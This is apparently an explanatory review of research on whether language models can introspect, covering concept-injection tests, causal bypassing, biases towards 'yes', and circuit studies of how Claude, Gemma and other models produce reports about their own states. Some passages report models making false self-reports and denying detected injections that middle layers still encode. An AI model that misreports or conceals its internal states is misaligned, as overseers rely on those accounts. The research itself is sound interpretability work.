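In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer", a method for reading its activations detected a "soccer" pattern. When the researchers replaced it with an equally strong "rugby" pattern, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. The pattern therefore influenced Claude's answer, rather than merely reflecting a choice the model had made elsewhere.

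### Lindsey's caveats

The experiments verify only a small part of what the models wrote. When Lindsey injected a vector made from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly reported something related to loudness or shouting, but also called it "overly intense". In other responses, models claimed emotional reactions. Lindsey had no way to check these details, and the prompt's description of injected thoughts may have suggested some of them. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness.

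Each experiment used only one or a few prompts, and the results may depend on the wording. The models also differed in many ways, so the better scores of Opus 4 and 4.1 don't show that greater capability causes better introspection.

A concept vector may carry meanings other than the intended one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study published in July 2026, examined which part of a vector leads a model to report the concept. The researchers made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into two parts. One part combined up to 16 directions that tend to make the model say particular words later. It accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but when the researchers scaled it up and injected it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often reported the concept. The remaining part produced few reports, even at several times the strength. But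 the researchers built this version of the test from an answer that already claimed to have detected a thought, so it seems to be more informative about naming a concept than about detecting one.

The most important caveat is that models never encounter concept injection during training, and the edited activations may fall outside the range that occurs naturally. A successful trial shows that a change in activations can lead to a correct report, but not that the model uses the same process when a user asks why it refused a request. A model that fails to report an injected state might still be able to report some natural ones.

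The experiments also don't identify the mechanism. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is a set of narrow circuits, each supporting one ability, rather than a general capacity to inspect internal states. The injection causes the report, but it could do so through a path that doesn't involve the state the model describes, which is known as causal bypassing. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the experiments on a wide range of models and concluded that factors other than introspection can account for much of the apparent success.

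## What else could explain a model's correct report of an injected concept?

### Two routes from injection to report

An injection can cause a correct report even if the model has detected nothing. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* and explained it with two causal diagrams. In the one that a test of introspection needs, the intervention changes an internal state, and that state causes the report. In the other, the intervention is a common cause of the state and the report, and the state has no effect on the report.

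In both cases, the report is correct and changes when the experimenter injects a different concept. A correct report therefore can't show which diagram applies, since steering makes the model likely to name the injected concept anyway.

Detecting an injection seemed to be better evidence. Lindsey's vector for capital letters, for example, is unrelated to the idea of injection, so Morris and Plunkett saw no way for it to make a model claim an injection except through the altered state. They wrote that Lindsey's detection test was the only experiment they knew of that effectively ruled out causal bypassing.

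A reader of their post disagreed and offered an analogy. Suppose you are writing a play, and someone bets you $1,000 that you can't work the word "aardvark" into it naturally. In your next scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks what the patient feels. You can win by having the patient report seeing an aardvark, although you aren't seeing one yourself. Steering might similarly push the model to mention the concept, and claiming to notice an injected thought would be a natural way to bring it up. Mild steering towards "ocean" often has this kind of effect, producing a sentence about a walk on the beach that leads up to the word.

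Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and added a note that detection might not avoid the problem either. Lindsey responded to the objection by adding a prompt that let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The reader considered the result decent but not conclusive evidence for Lindsey's interpretation. In a harder test suggested in the same discussion, the experimenter would tell the model that the injected thoughts are about one concept and then inject another. A model inclined to say yes just so it could mention the second concept would then have less reason to do so.

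### Traits that come from fine-tuning

Causal bypassing also affects experiments that give a model a trait by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking. The models might have drawn on their preference for risk to answer, or the training might have stored "I am risk-seeking" as a separate fact, which they would go on reporting even if they lost the preference. Betley and colleagues said it was unclear whether the trait caused the report or the same training data caused both.

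Plunkett, Morris and two colleagues ran a better-controlled study the same year. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options, such as condos or refrigerators, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each option had five attributes, and the researchers randomly assigned each person a weight for each attribute, from −100 to 100. The training data contained 5,000 example choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how heavily they had weighed each attribute.

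| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights with the weights behind the models' choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Models' reports with the weights behind their choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports by models without the fine-tuning with the same weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models' reports after training on accurate self-reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so a model could not guess them from what people usually want. It also could not work them out from its own choices, which were in other conversations. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in research on self-reports. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may still have stored facts about the preferences alongside the preferences themselves.

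One of their results is harder to explain this way. Training on accurate self-reports also improved the models' reports about choices in areas the fine-tuning had never covered, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The fine-tuning did not create the preferences behind those choices, so it could not have taught the models matching descriptions of them, although the models' original training might have.

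A more direct test would be to suppress the trait after fine-tuning, for example by ablation, and ask the model about it again. If the model stopped taking risks but still called itself risk-seeking, its report would come from stored knowledge. Such knowledge can be accurate, but Morris and Plunkett expect it to be less reliable in situations unlike those in training.

### A general push towards "yes"

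Lindsey found no general push towards "yes" in Claude Opus 4.1, but Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found one in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected an injected thought there, and measured:

d = logit("YES") − logit("NO")

Without an injection, d was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO". If any rise in d counts as a detection, the model detected 97.3% of the strongest injections at the earliest layer. But when the researchers injected the same vectors while asking unrelated factual questions, as Lindsey had, d rose just as much. At that setting, the average rise was 3.19 for the detection question and 3.22 for the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises correlated at 0.999. The model also still preferred "NO" on average, since d rose only from −3.96 to −0.77.

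Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or Entropy?*, argues that Lindsey's control could have missed such a push because it counted answers. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, then:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose an injection adds 3 to d, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", on every question. For a factual question with an obvious "no", d might go from −8 to −5, which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.03% to 0.7%. For a question about injected thoughts, d might go from −1 to 2, which raises that probability from 27% to 88%. An experimenter who counted answers would see a large effect on the question about injected thoughts and almost none on the factual question.

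Sridharan therefore compared the changes in d on both kinds of question, using 14 open models and 50 concepts. On average, d rose only 0.013 more on the detection question than on factual questions. But this difference ranged from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion. When models vary this much, an average near zero doesn't rule out that some of them detect injections.

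The size of the change depended mainly on how sure the model had been beforehand, and confident "no" answers moved furthest towards "yes". Sridharan then asked questions with an obvious "yes" answer, such as whether the Earth is round, and in several models the injections moved the answer towards "no". This suggests that injections push d towards zero, making the model less sure of either answer, rather than favouring "yes". Some models did not follow this pattern, and Sridharan describes the experiment as noisy. If this explanation is right, the near-perfect match that Hahami and colleagues found should occur only when a model is about equally confident on both kinds of question.

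Neither a push towards "yes" nor a loss of confidence can explain success on a question with ten possible answers. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both abilities disappeared when the researchers injected the concept in later layers.

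In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added "none" as a possible answer. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words, or nowhere, and scored only the first token of the answer.

| Model | Right word identified after an injection | "None" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

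These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the results varied a lot from one way to another. Zou and colleagues also chose the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately in earlier trials, so the figures are too high for a typical concept. But random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the models were not just responding to a large change.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found a similar difference. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random-vector injections, and it never reported an injection when there was none. Random vectors are an imperfect control, however. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two vectors of the same size can disrupt a model by different amounts, and that much of a random vector may have little effect on later layers.

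A general push towards "yes" therefore explains the yes-or-no results in Llama 3.1 8B, but not that model's ability to locate an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a push is also hard to reconcile with the circuit traced in another model. The question is still partly open for Claude, because only Anthropic has the access needed to compare its logits.

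### Detecting an injection without knowing what it is

Even if models detect injections, they may not be able to identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
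| Correct naming at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The detection rates include only coherent responses, which were a small minority at some settings. The control groups were also small, and zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple". Asked to name a word without steering, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%, so this may be its default example of a word. Llama gave "apple" a probability of only 0.01% on the same request, but "apple" was still its most common wrong guess. Both models' wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect more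 near misses, such as "lake" for "ocean".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but have no reliable access to what it is. When a model names the right concept, it does so because steering has made that word more likely. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which someone notices a change in their response and makes up a plausible cause.

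The wrong guesses alone show only that a model can detect an injection without knowing its content, because trials in which the model did have access to the concept would mostly end up among the correct answers. But two further experiments also separated detection from naming. In one, the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok." with the injected word, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In the other, they stopped steering before the model began its answer. Correct mentions of the concept fell sharply, while detection depended much less on continued steering.

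Steered models also made other false claims. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the models said that another model had received an injection as often as they said it of themselves. Lederman and Mahowald interpret this as a bias towards answering "yes" to this kind of question, and base their later analyses on layers where the bias was low. At those layers, the models claimed to have detected an injected thought more often than they made any of the false claims. They probably do detect injections there, but the raw rates overstate how often.

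Correct reports may also depend on details of the set-up. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a 2026 forum post, reports no successes in 400 trials with the same Llama model under Lindsey's stricter criterion.

Sridharan's results also suggest that detection doesn't depend on content. In a version of the test suggested in the discussion of causal bypassing, Sridharan injected either a concept such as "oceans" or an unrelated one such as "masquerades", then asked models whether they had detected a thought about oceans. A model that recognised the content should be more likely to say yes when the injected concept matched the question. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant increase.

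In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a different method and found more sensitivity to content. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then switched the steering off before asking about the injection. The injection could still affect the answer through attention to those earlier tokens. In a comment on Sridharan's post, one of the researchers argued that steering during the answer adds noise and makes it impossible to tell whether the model recognised the concept or was pushed to say it.

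The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one, so a mere tendency to say "death" would not make the model choose the number beside it. At a layer close to the output and with the most favourable prompt, the model's preferred number was right 99.9% of the time for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, compared with log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, for perfect identification.

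Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them as an injection. If an earlier passage has become more death-related, the model will naturally choose "death" from a list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also report that the model identified the concept best with a prompt under which it detected injections no better than chance. So information about the concept reaches the later layers, but it is not clear that the model uses it to decide whether an injection took place.

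### Confusing an injection with a strange prompt

A model that notices something unusual might not know that the cause is inside it. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting either.

Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding trials in which they put strange statements in the prompt, such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi", but left the activations alone. In one version, the model could answer only "injection" or "no injection". The table gives the share of trials on which each model reported an injection.

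| Model | Ordinary trial | Real injection | Strange prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection over four times as often when there was none as when there was one. The model had no way to report that the prompt was the cause, which makes this result less damning. When told that it is obsessed with sushi and that a researcher can plant thoughts in its mind, a model might reasonably infer that the researcher planted the obsession.

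In another version, the prompt explained all three kinds of trial and let the model choose among them. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

| Actual trial | "Nothing happened" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Real injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Strange prompt only | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model clearly responded to real injections, since only about a fifth of those trials led it to say that nothing had happened. But it attributed what had happened to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models they tested detect anomalies in general, not changes to their activations in particular.

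When Llama reported a manipulation, it called it an injection more often if there had been one (52% of the time) than if only the prompt was strange (38%). These figures varied widely between concepts, so the difference may not be reliable. Llama also said that nothing had happened on 55% of the trials with a strange prompt. These trials were the easier ones, because the manipulation was in the text. Some of its errors may therefore come from misunderstanding the task rather than from lacking access to its activations.

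The choice of layer may have made the task harder too. In the main version of the three-way test, the best setting for Llama 3.1 70B put the injection at layer 2 of 80. Changing the residual stream that early is not very different from changing the words. Lindsey's injections worked best at much deeper layers, where the two kinds of change should be easier to tell apart, but nobody has published results of the three-way test on Claude.

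Other studies give mixed evidence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered their model's activations but in some runs told it that they had fine-tuned its weights. It did about as well as when they told it the truth, so it apparently could not tell which kind of change they had made. Zou and colleagues, on the other hand, replaced one word in their list of ten with the name of the concept instead of injecting it. Their models rarely picked out that word, so they were not just looking for the concept in the text. But an unrelated word is hardly strange in a list of unrelated words, so this test does not show much about how models respond to strange prompts.

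### Does noticing an anomaly count as introspection?

A model might be able to tell that something inside it is unusual, but not what changed or how. Zou and colleagues would count this as introspective access, provided that the report meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality and is not a direct translation of the change into an answer. They therefore don't treat anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection.

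For a report to count as introspection, Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own processing as such. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length. Its reports could be accurate and caused by the altered state, but the program would only be reacting to the vector's length. Sentiment classification also depends on a model's activations, and it isn't usually called introspection.

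Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose another definition of introspection, under which a process counts if it gives more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. Whether detecting an injection qualifies depends on what the third party can see. Someone with only the transcript would have no evidence of an injection, but someone with the activations might detect it with little computation by measuring their length.

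No experiment can settle which of these definitions is right, but the groups' claims conflict much less than they seem to. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they have shown "intervention reporting", not the kind of self-monitoring that Singh and colleagues look for. Singh and colleagues grant that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what a model can do. They also say passing their three-way test would not satisfy their own definition.

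The remaining disagreement is factual. It concerns how specific the detection is, whether the content of the injection contributes to it, and whether models can distinguish an altered activation from an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues suggest further tests. If a model represents its processing as abnormal, it should also recognise other relevant kinds of abnormality and use that information elsewhere, for example by expressing less confidence in its answers. To check whether a detector responds to the length of a vector, researchers can also try long vectors without an injection and injections that leave the length unchanged.

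### Denials are weak evidence too

These alternatives all concern a model that answers "yes", but a model that answers "no" may still have information about the injection. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave a model only a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to just 0.3%. When they added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer's earlier internal states can influence its later ones, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Because the added text had almost no effect without an injection, it did not just make the model more likely to answer "yes" in general.

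The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers to show roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58–62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in their larger models. When the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times the ratio without an injection. On simple questions whose correct answer was no, injections lowered that ratio, so a general push towards "yes" is an unlikely explanation.

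The logit lens readings are observational, so they show that a "yes" can be decoded from those layers, but not that the model had recognised an injection and then suppressed its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models not to claim unusual abilities, but they did not test this.

The control questions are only partly reassuring. Injections changed the answers to questions with an obvious yes or no by less than 0.2 percentage points, but Sridharan would expect a push not to show on such questions. On questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the answers changed by as much as 25.8 points, and with some prompts they changed more than the answers to the question about injections.

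The document's effect also seems to have little to do with what it explains. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler text helped most, bringing accuracy to 84%, where chance was 50%. The explanatory document raised accuracy in Qwen but lowered it from 75.2% to 37.9% in Llama 3.3 70B. A researcher who tried only one prompt could have concluded that either model couldn't detect injections.

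## What inside the model produces reports about its own state?

Behavioural tests of concept injection compare a model's inputs with its outputs, so they cannot easily show whether a report depends on the altered state or is produced by a route that bypasses it. These two possibilities imply different activations between input and output, and researchers can test for the difference by intervening a second time.

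Researchers can test in two ways whether a component, C, carries the effect of an injected concept on the model's report. They can inject the concept while holding C at the value it has without an injection. If the report depends on C, it should disappear. They can also skip the injection and set C to the value it had with one, which should produce a report. Even if both predictions hold, C may not represent the state described in the report. It might only make the model more likely to answer "yes".

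### From injection to "yes"

Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran both kinds of experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and asked the model Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. The model detected about 39% of the injections and raised no false alarms.

Ablating whole attention layers after the injection had little effect on detection. The MLP in layer 45 mattered most. Replacing its output with its average from runs without an injection lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component that significantly raised detection when its output from an injected run was patched into an ordinary one.

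Macar and colleagues studied what the MLPs were doing with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output as a sum of features. They picked the 200 features that pushed the answer most strongly towards "No" and called them gates. Gates tend to be most active without an injection, and the leading ones become inactive as an injection gets stronger, whether the experimenter adds or subtracts the concept vector.

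When the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they injected nothing but set the gates to the values they take during an injection, the model reported detecting a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" had almost no effect. An injection therefore makes Gemma answer "Yes" largely by suppressing a default "No".

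Earlier features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, switch off the gates. Each carrier becomes more active as the model's activations move in a particular direction. Some are specific to a topic, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and changes of subject. Removing the carriers' response roughly doubled the activity of the leading gate. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and removing the top-ranked ones lowered detection only modestly. The evidence for the carriers' role is therefore weaker than the evidence for the gates.

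Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the model. Detection was most common when the researchers injected the concept in the middle layers, whereas naming kept improving towards the late layers. They measured naming separately by starting the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought. Returning the gates to their ordinary values lowered correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. These results fit Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect an injection without identifying its content. An answer such as "I detect a thought about bread" seems to combine the results of two largely separate processes.

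### Does a single direction produce the "yes"?

Some concept vectors might just happen to overlap with a direction that makes the model agree. To check, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They took the direction d between the two groups' averages and split each concept vector v into two parts:

v = (v · d)d + remainder

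They then swapped one part at a time with the corresponding part from a random concept in the other group. If only the part along d mattered, swapping it would reverse the two groups' detection rates, and swapping the remainder would leave the rates unchanged.

| Detection rate | Original vector | Part along d exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often-detected concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
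| Rarely detected concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts turned out to matter, and by similar amounts.

Another experiment counts against a broader explanation, that injections push the answer towards "yes" linearly, in proportion to their size along one or more directions. The researchers took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected the difference between their vectors as both A − B and B − A. If the effect were linear, reversing an injection that pushed towards "yes" would push towards "no", so at most one of the two could trigger a detection. Yet both did in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of rarely detected ones.

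This evidence doesn't count against an effect that is the same in both directions, such as the loss of confidence Sridharan proposed. If any disturbance lowers a model's confidence in its "no", opposite injections could both produce a "yes", and gates that become inactive in both cases would be a plausible mechanism. Many of the gates are active on text just before or within negative answers of all kinds, so they may not be specific to questions about injected thoughts. Measuring the same gates while the model answers unrelated questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

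### The part played by preference training

Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. To find out when this changes, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from successive stages of training. False alarms were still common after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. They almost vanished after direct preference optimisation, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt.

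The researchers then repeated this stage on a small scale, starting from the fine-tuned OLMo. After preference training, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, but it was 13.5 points below when the model was instead trained only to imitate the better answers. No particular subject in the training data was necessary, so the ability does not seem to come from examples about introspection.

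Preference training may have helped partly by teaching the model to answer "no" unless something interferes. It may also have built some of the detection mechanism, since the leading gate responded much more weakly to injections in the version of Gemma without this training. But the training also seems to have made the model too reluctant to report injections. When the researchers removed the direction that controls refusals, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

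### Whether something changed, and where

Zou and colleagues traced a different kind of report. In their test, a model says which of ten labelled words received an injection, or answers "none". Each run with an injection has a matching run with identical text and no injection. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the injection from its own writing, and nobody had to interpret its reply. All three models did far better than the 10% expected from guessing among the ten words.

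A learned search, which patched attention heads' outputs at the last token of the prompt, found 32 heads in the middle layers of each model that affected whether it reported a position at all. Patching these "gate heads" with their values from an injected run made the model report positions in a run without an injection. A separate search found 32 heads whose ordinary values, when patched in, made the model answer "none" despite an injection. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects. The gate heads are different from the gates in Gemma 3 27B, which are MLP features.

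One or two heads in a later layer, which Zou and colleagues call router heads, affected which position the model reported. When the researchers injected a concept at one word, these heads attended more to the token just after it. When the researchers instead forced the heads to attend to the token after a different word, that word's position became the most common answer in all three models, though less reliably in Gemma.

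In the most informative experiment, the researchers ran each model without an injection but replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at a different position. The table shows how often each model then named each position.

| Model | Position from the gate heads' run | Position from the router heads' run | Each other position, on average |
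|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% |

The models' answers followed the position from the router heads' run. Llama chose the position from the gate heads' run no more often than positions unrelated to either injection. But the router heads were not enough by themselves. When the gate heads had their ordinary values, the models answered "none" much more often than after a normal injection, even when the router heads carried the position. This is evidence against the simplest kind of bypass, in which the model turns the injected vector directly into a label.

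The gate heads also respond to more than the size of a disturbance. Where a head attends depends on how its query compares with vectors called keys. By the researchers' main measure, concepts that the models located well changed the keys by only 8–22% more than concepts they located badly. But the gate heads' queries responded 20–80% more strongly to the changes from the well-located concepts.

These results call for caution for two reasons. The search chose gate heads for their effect on the answer, and such searches can find routes that a model rarely uses. The injections also came very early, after the first layer in Llama and Gemma and the fourth in Qwen, where altering an activation is similar to altering a word.

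The two studies also disagree about which parts matter. Macar and colleagues found no attention head that was critical, and Zou and colleagues did not examine MLPs. The difference in tasks may explain much of the disagreement. To locate an injection, a model must carry information from one of ten positions to the answer, and only attention heads can do that. Zou and colleagues also point out that a transcoder approximates a model's computation, so its features may not match the model's own.

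### A state the model formed itself

In these experiments, the researchers created the state that the model reported, and Lindsey warned that a model might report its natural states by some other process. The experiment in which researchers changed Claude's answer from soccer to rugby avoids this problem, because Claude picked the sport itself. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 14 categories of item.

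To find the choice in the activations, they developed a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. This one records how much each number in the residual stream at the end of the model would change if a number at layer ℓ changed slightly:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The average covers all positions t, the same and later positions t′, and 1,000 prompts. The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and then applies the model's usual final steps:

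lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W is the matrix that converts the final vector into a score for each token, and norm is the rescaling applied before it. The result ranks every token by how strongly the activation inclines the model to write it, now or later, in an average context. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. Averaging over contexts is meant to separate a general readiness to mention something from how the model is using it in one prompt.

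Each token also has a lens vector, its row of the matrix WJ_ℓ. The J-space is the set of activations that can be written as a positively weighted sum of a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

The researchers measured how much of the "soccer" and "rugby" vectors the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. Amounts of 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5. The change in Claude's answer shows that the answer depended on a "soccer" pattern that had formed without any intervention. The edited state is still artificial, but it replaces one ordinary pattern with another.

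It is less clear that the pattern was a memory of a choice. The pattern was strong in a late layer, immediately before the answer, and across categories the lens matched the answer better in layers closer to the output. It might have been preparation for saying "soccer", in which case Claude may not have chosen a sport until it had to name one.

Gurnee and colleagues next tested whether the J-space matters more for reports than the rest of the activation. For their test of injected thoughts, they had split each concept vector into a small part inside the J-space, which led to most of the reports, and a part outside it. They now scaled both parts to the same size and used each to replace Claude's choice with another item. They counted a swap as a success if the new item entered the model's five most likely next words, even if Claude did not name it.

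| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

They then swapped the remainder again while clamping the relevant amounts in the J-space to their values from an unmodified run, at every layer and position. This time the swap had no effect. The remainder's small effect in the earlier swap must therefore have come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. Clamping also removed nearly all of the remainder's effect on reports of injected thoughts.

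### How much does the definition guarantee?

The Jacobian lens finds directions that make the model more likely to write particular words. Changing them should therefore change what the model writes, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some connection with reports is expected from how the lens is defined. This partly explains the gap between 59% and 5%. The researchers removed the part of each concept vector most closely tied to saying words, and what remained seldom made the model say the right word.

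Other results are more informative because the definition does not imply them. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8 without mentioning a spider. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" vectors changed the answer to 6, and swaps like this succeeded on 70% of 50 similar prompts. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, rather than that the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8".

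*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes a test that separates having a concept from being about to say it. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from early J-space layers hardly affected how well Claude named France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. This suggests that the vector is more than a tendency to say "France", since removing such a tendency should have made the word easier to avoid.

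The states that Claude reports also seem to affect more than its reports, but they aren't always the ones that control its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal "Spanish" and "French" vectors. Claude then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote fluent Spanish. The report depended on an internal state, as grounding requires, but it was wrong about the language Claude was reading. A second representation, outside the J-space, must have guided the writing.

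The evidence from other models is weaker. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda describes repeating some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping the model's chosen item had a "weak but positive causal effect". On questions like the one about the spider, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, perhaps because the questions were too easy. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic did not replicate. Nanda thinks this could be due to experimental error or to Qwen being less capable.

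The review also explains why errors in the lens matter more for interventions than for reading. If a lens vector only approximates the model's own direction for a concept, removing the vector leaves some of the concept behind, and adding it also adds the error. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several tokens to express.

### Does Claude have a global workspace?

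The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the global neuronal workspace theory. On this theory, the brain does most of its processing in specialised, unconscious systems, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of these systems can access. They hold that a conscious machine must make information globally available and monitor itself, for example by detecting its own errors and keeping track of what it knows.

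They see clear signs of global availability in the J-space. In one example from Anthropic, exchanging "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency as intended. That example is more successful than most. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swaps were twice as strong.

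For self-monitoring, Dehaene and Naccache find only "preliminary signatures". They note that when Claude tries and fails not to think about something, "damn" and words for failure appear in the lens. Each appeared in over 80% of trials in which the researchers told the model to suppress a thought, compared with at most 30% before its training as an assistant. The words look like a reaction to an error, but this evidence is observational. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that the failure causes the words, since the instruction itself might. To test this, an experimenter could remove the forbidden concept from the activations, keep the instruction, and see whether the words disappear.

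Dehaene and Naccache also list ways Claude differs from people. Signals in a brain circulate between regions and can sustain a thought, whereas a transformer's forward pass runs in one direction. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, a process called ignition. Later analyses found something similar in Claude, where ambiguous inputs settled into one interpretation at about the layer where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content. It is still unclear whether the J-space has limits like those of human attention. Dehaene and Naccache suggest further tests, including whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

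### Second-order representation and experience

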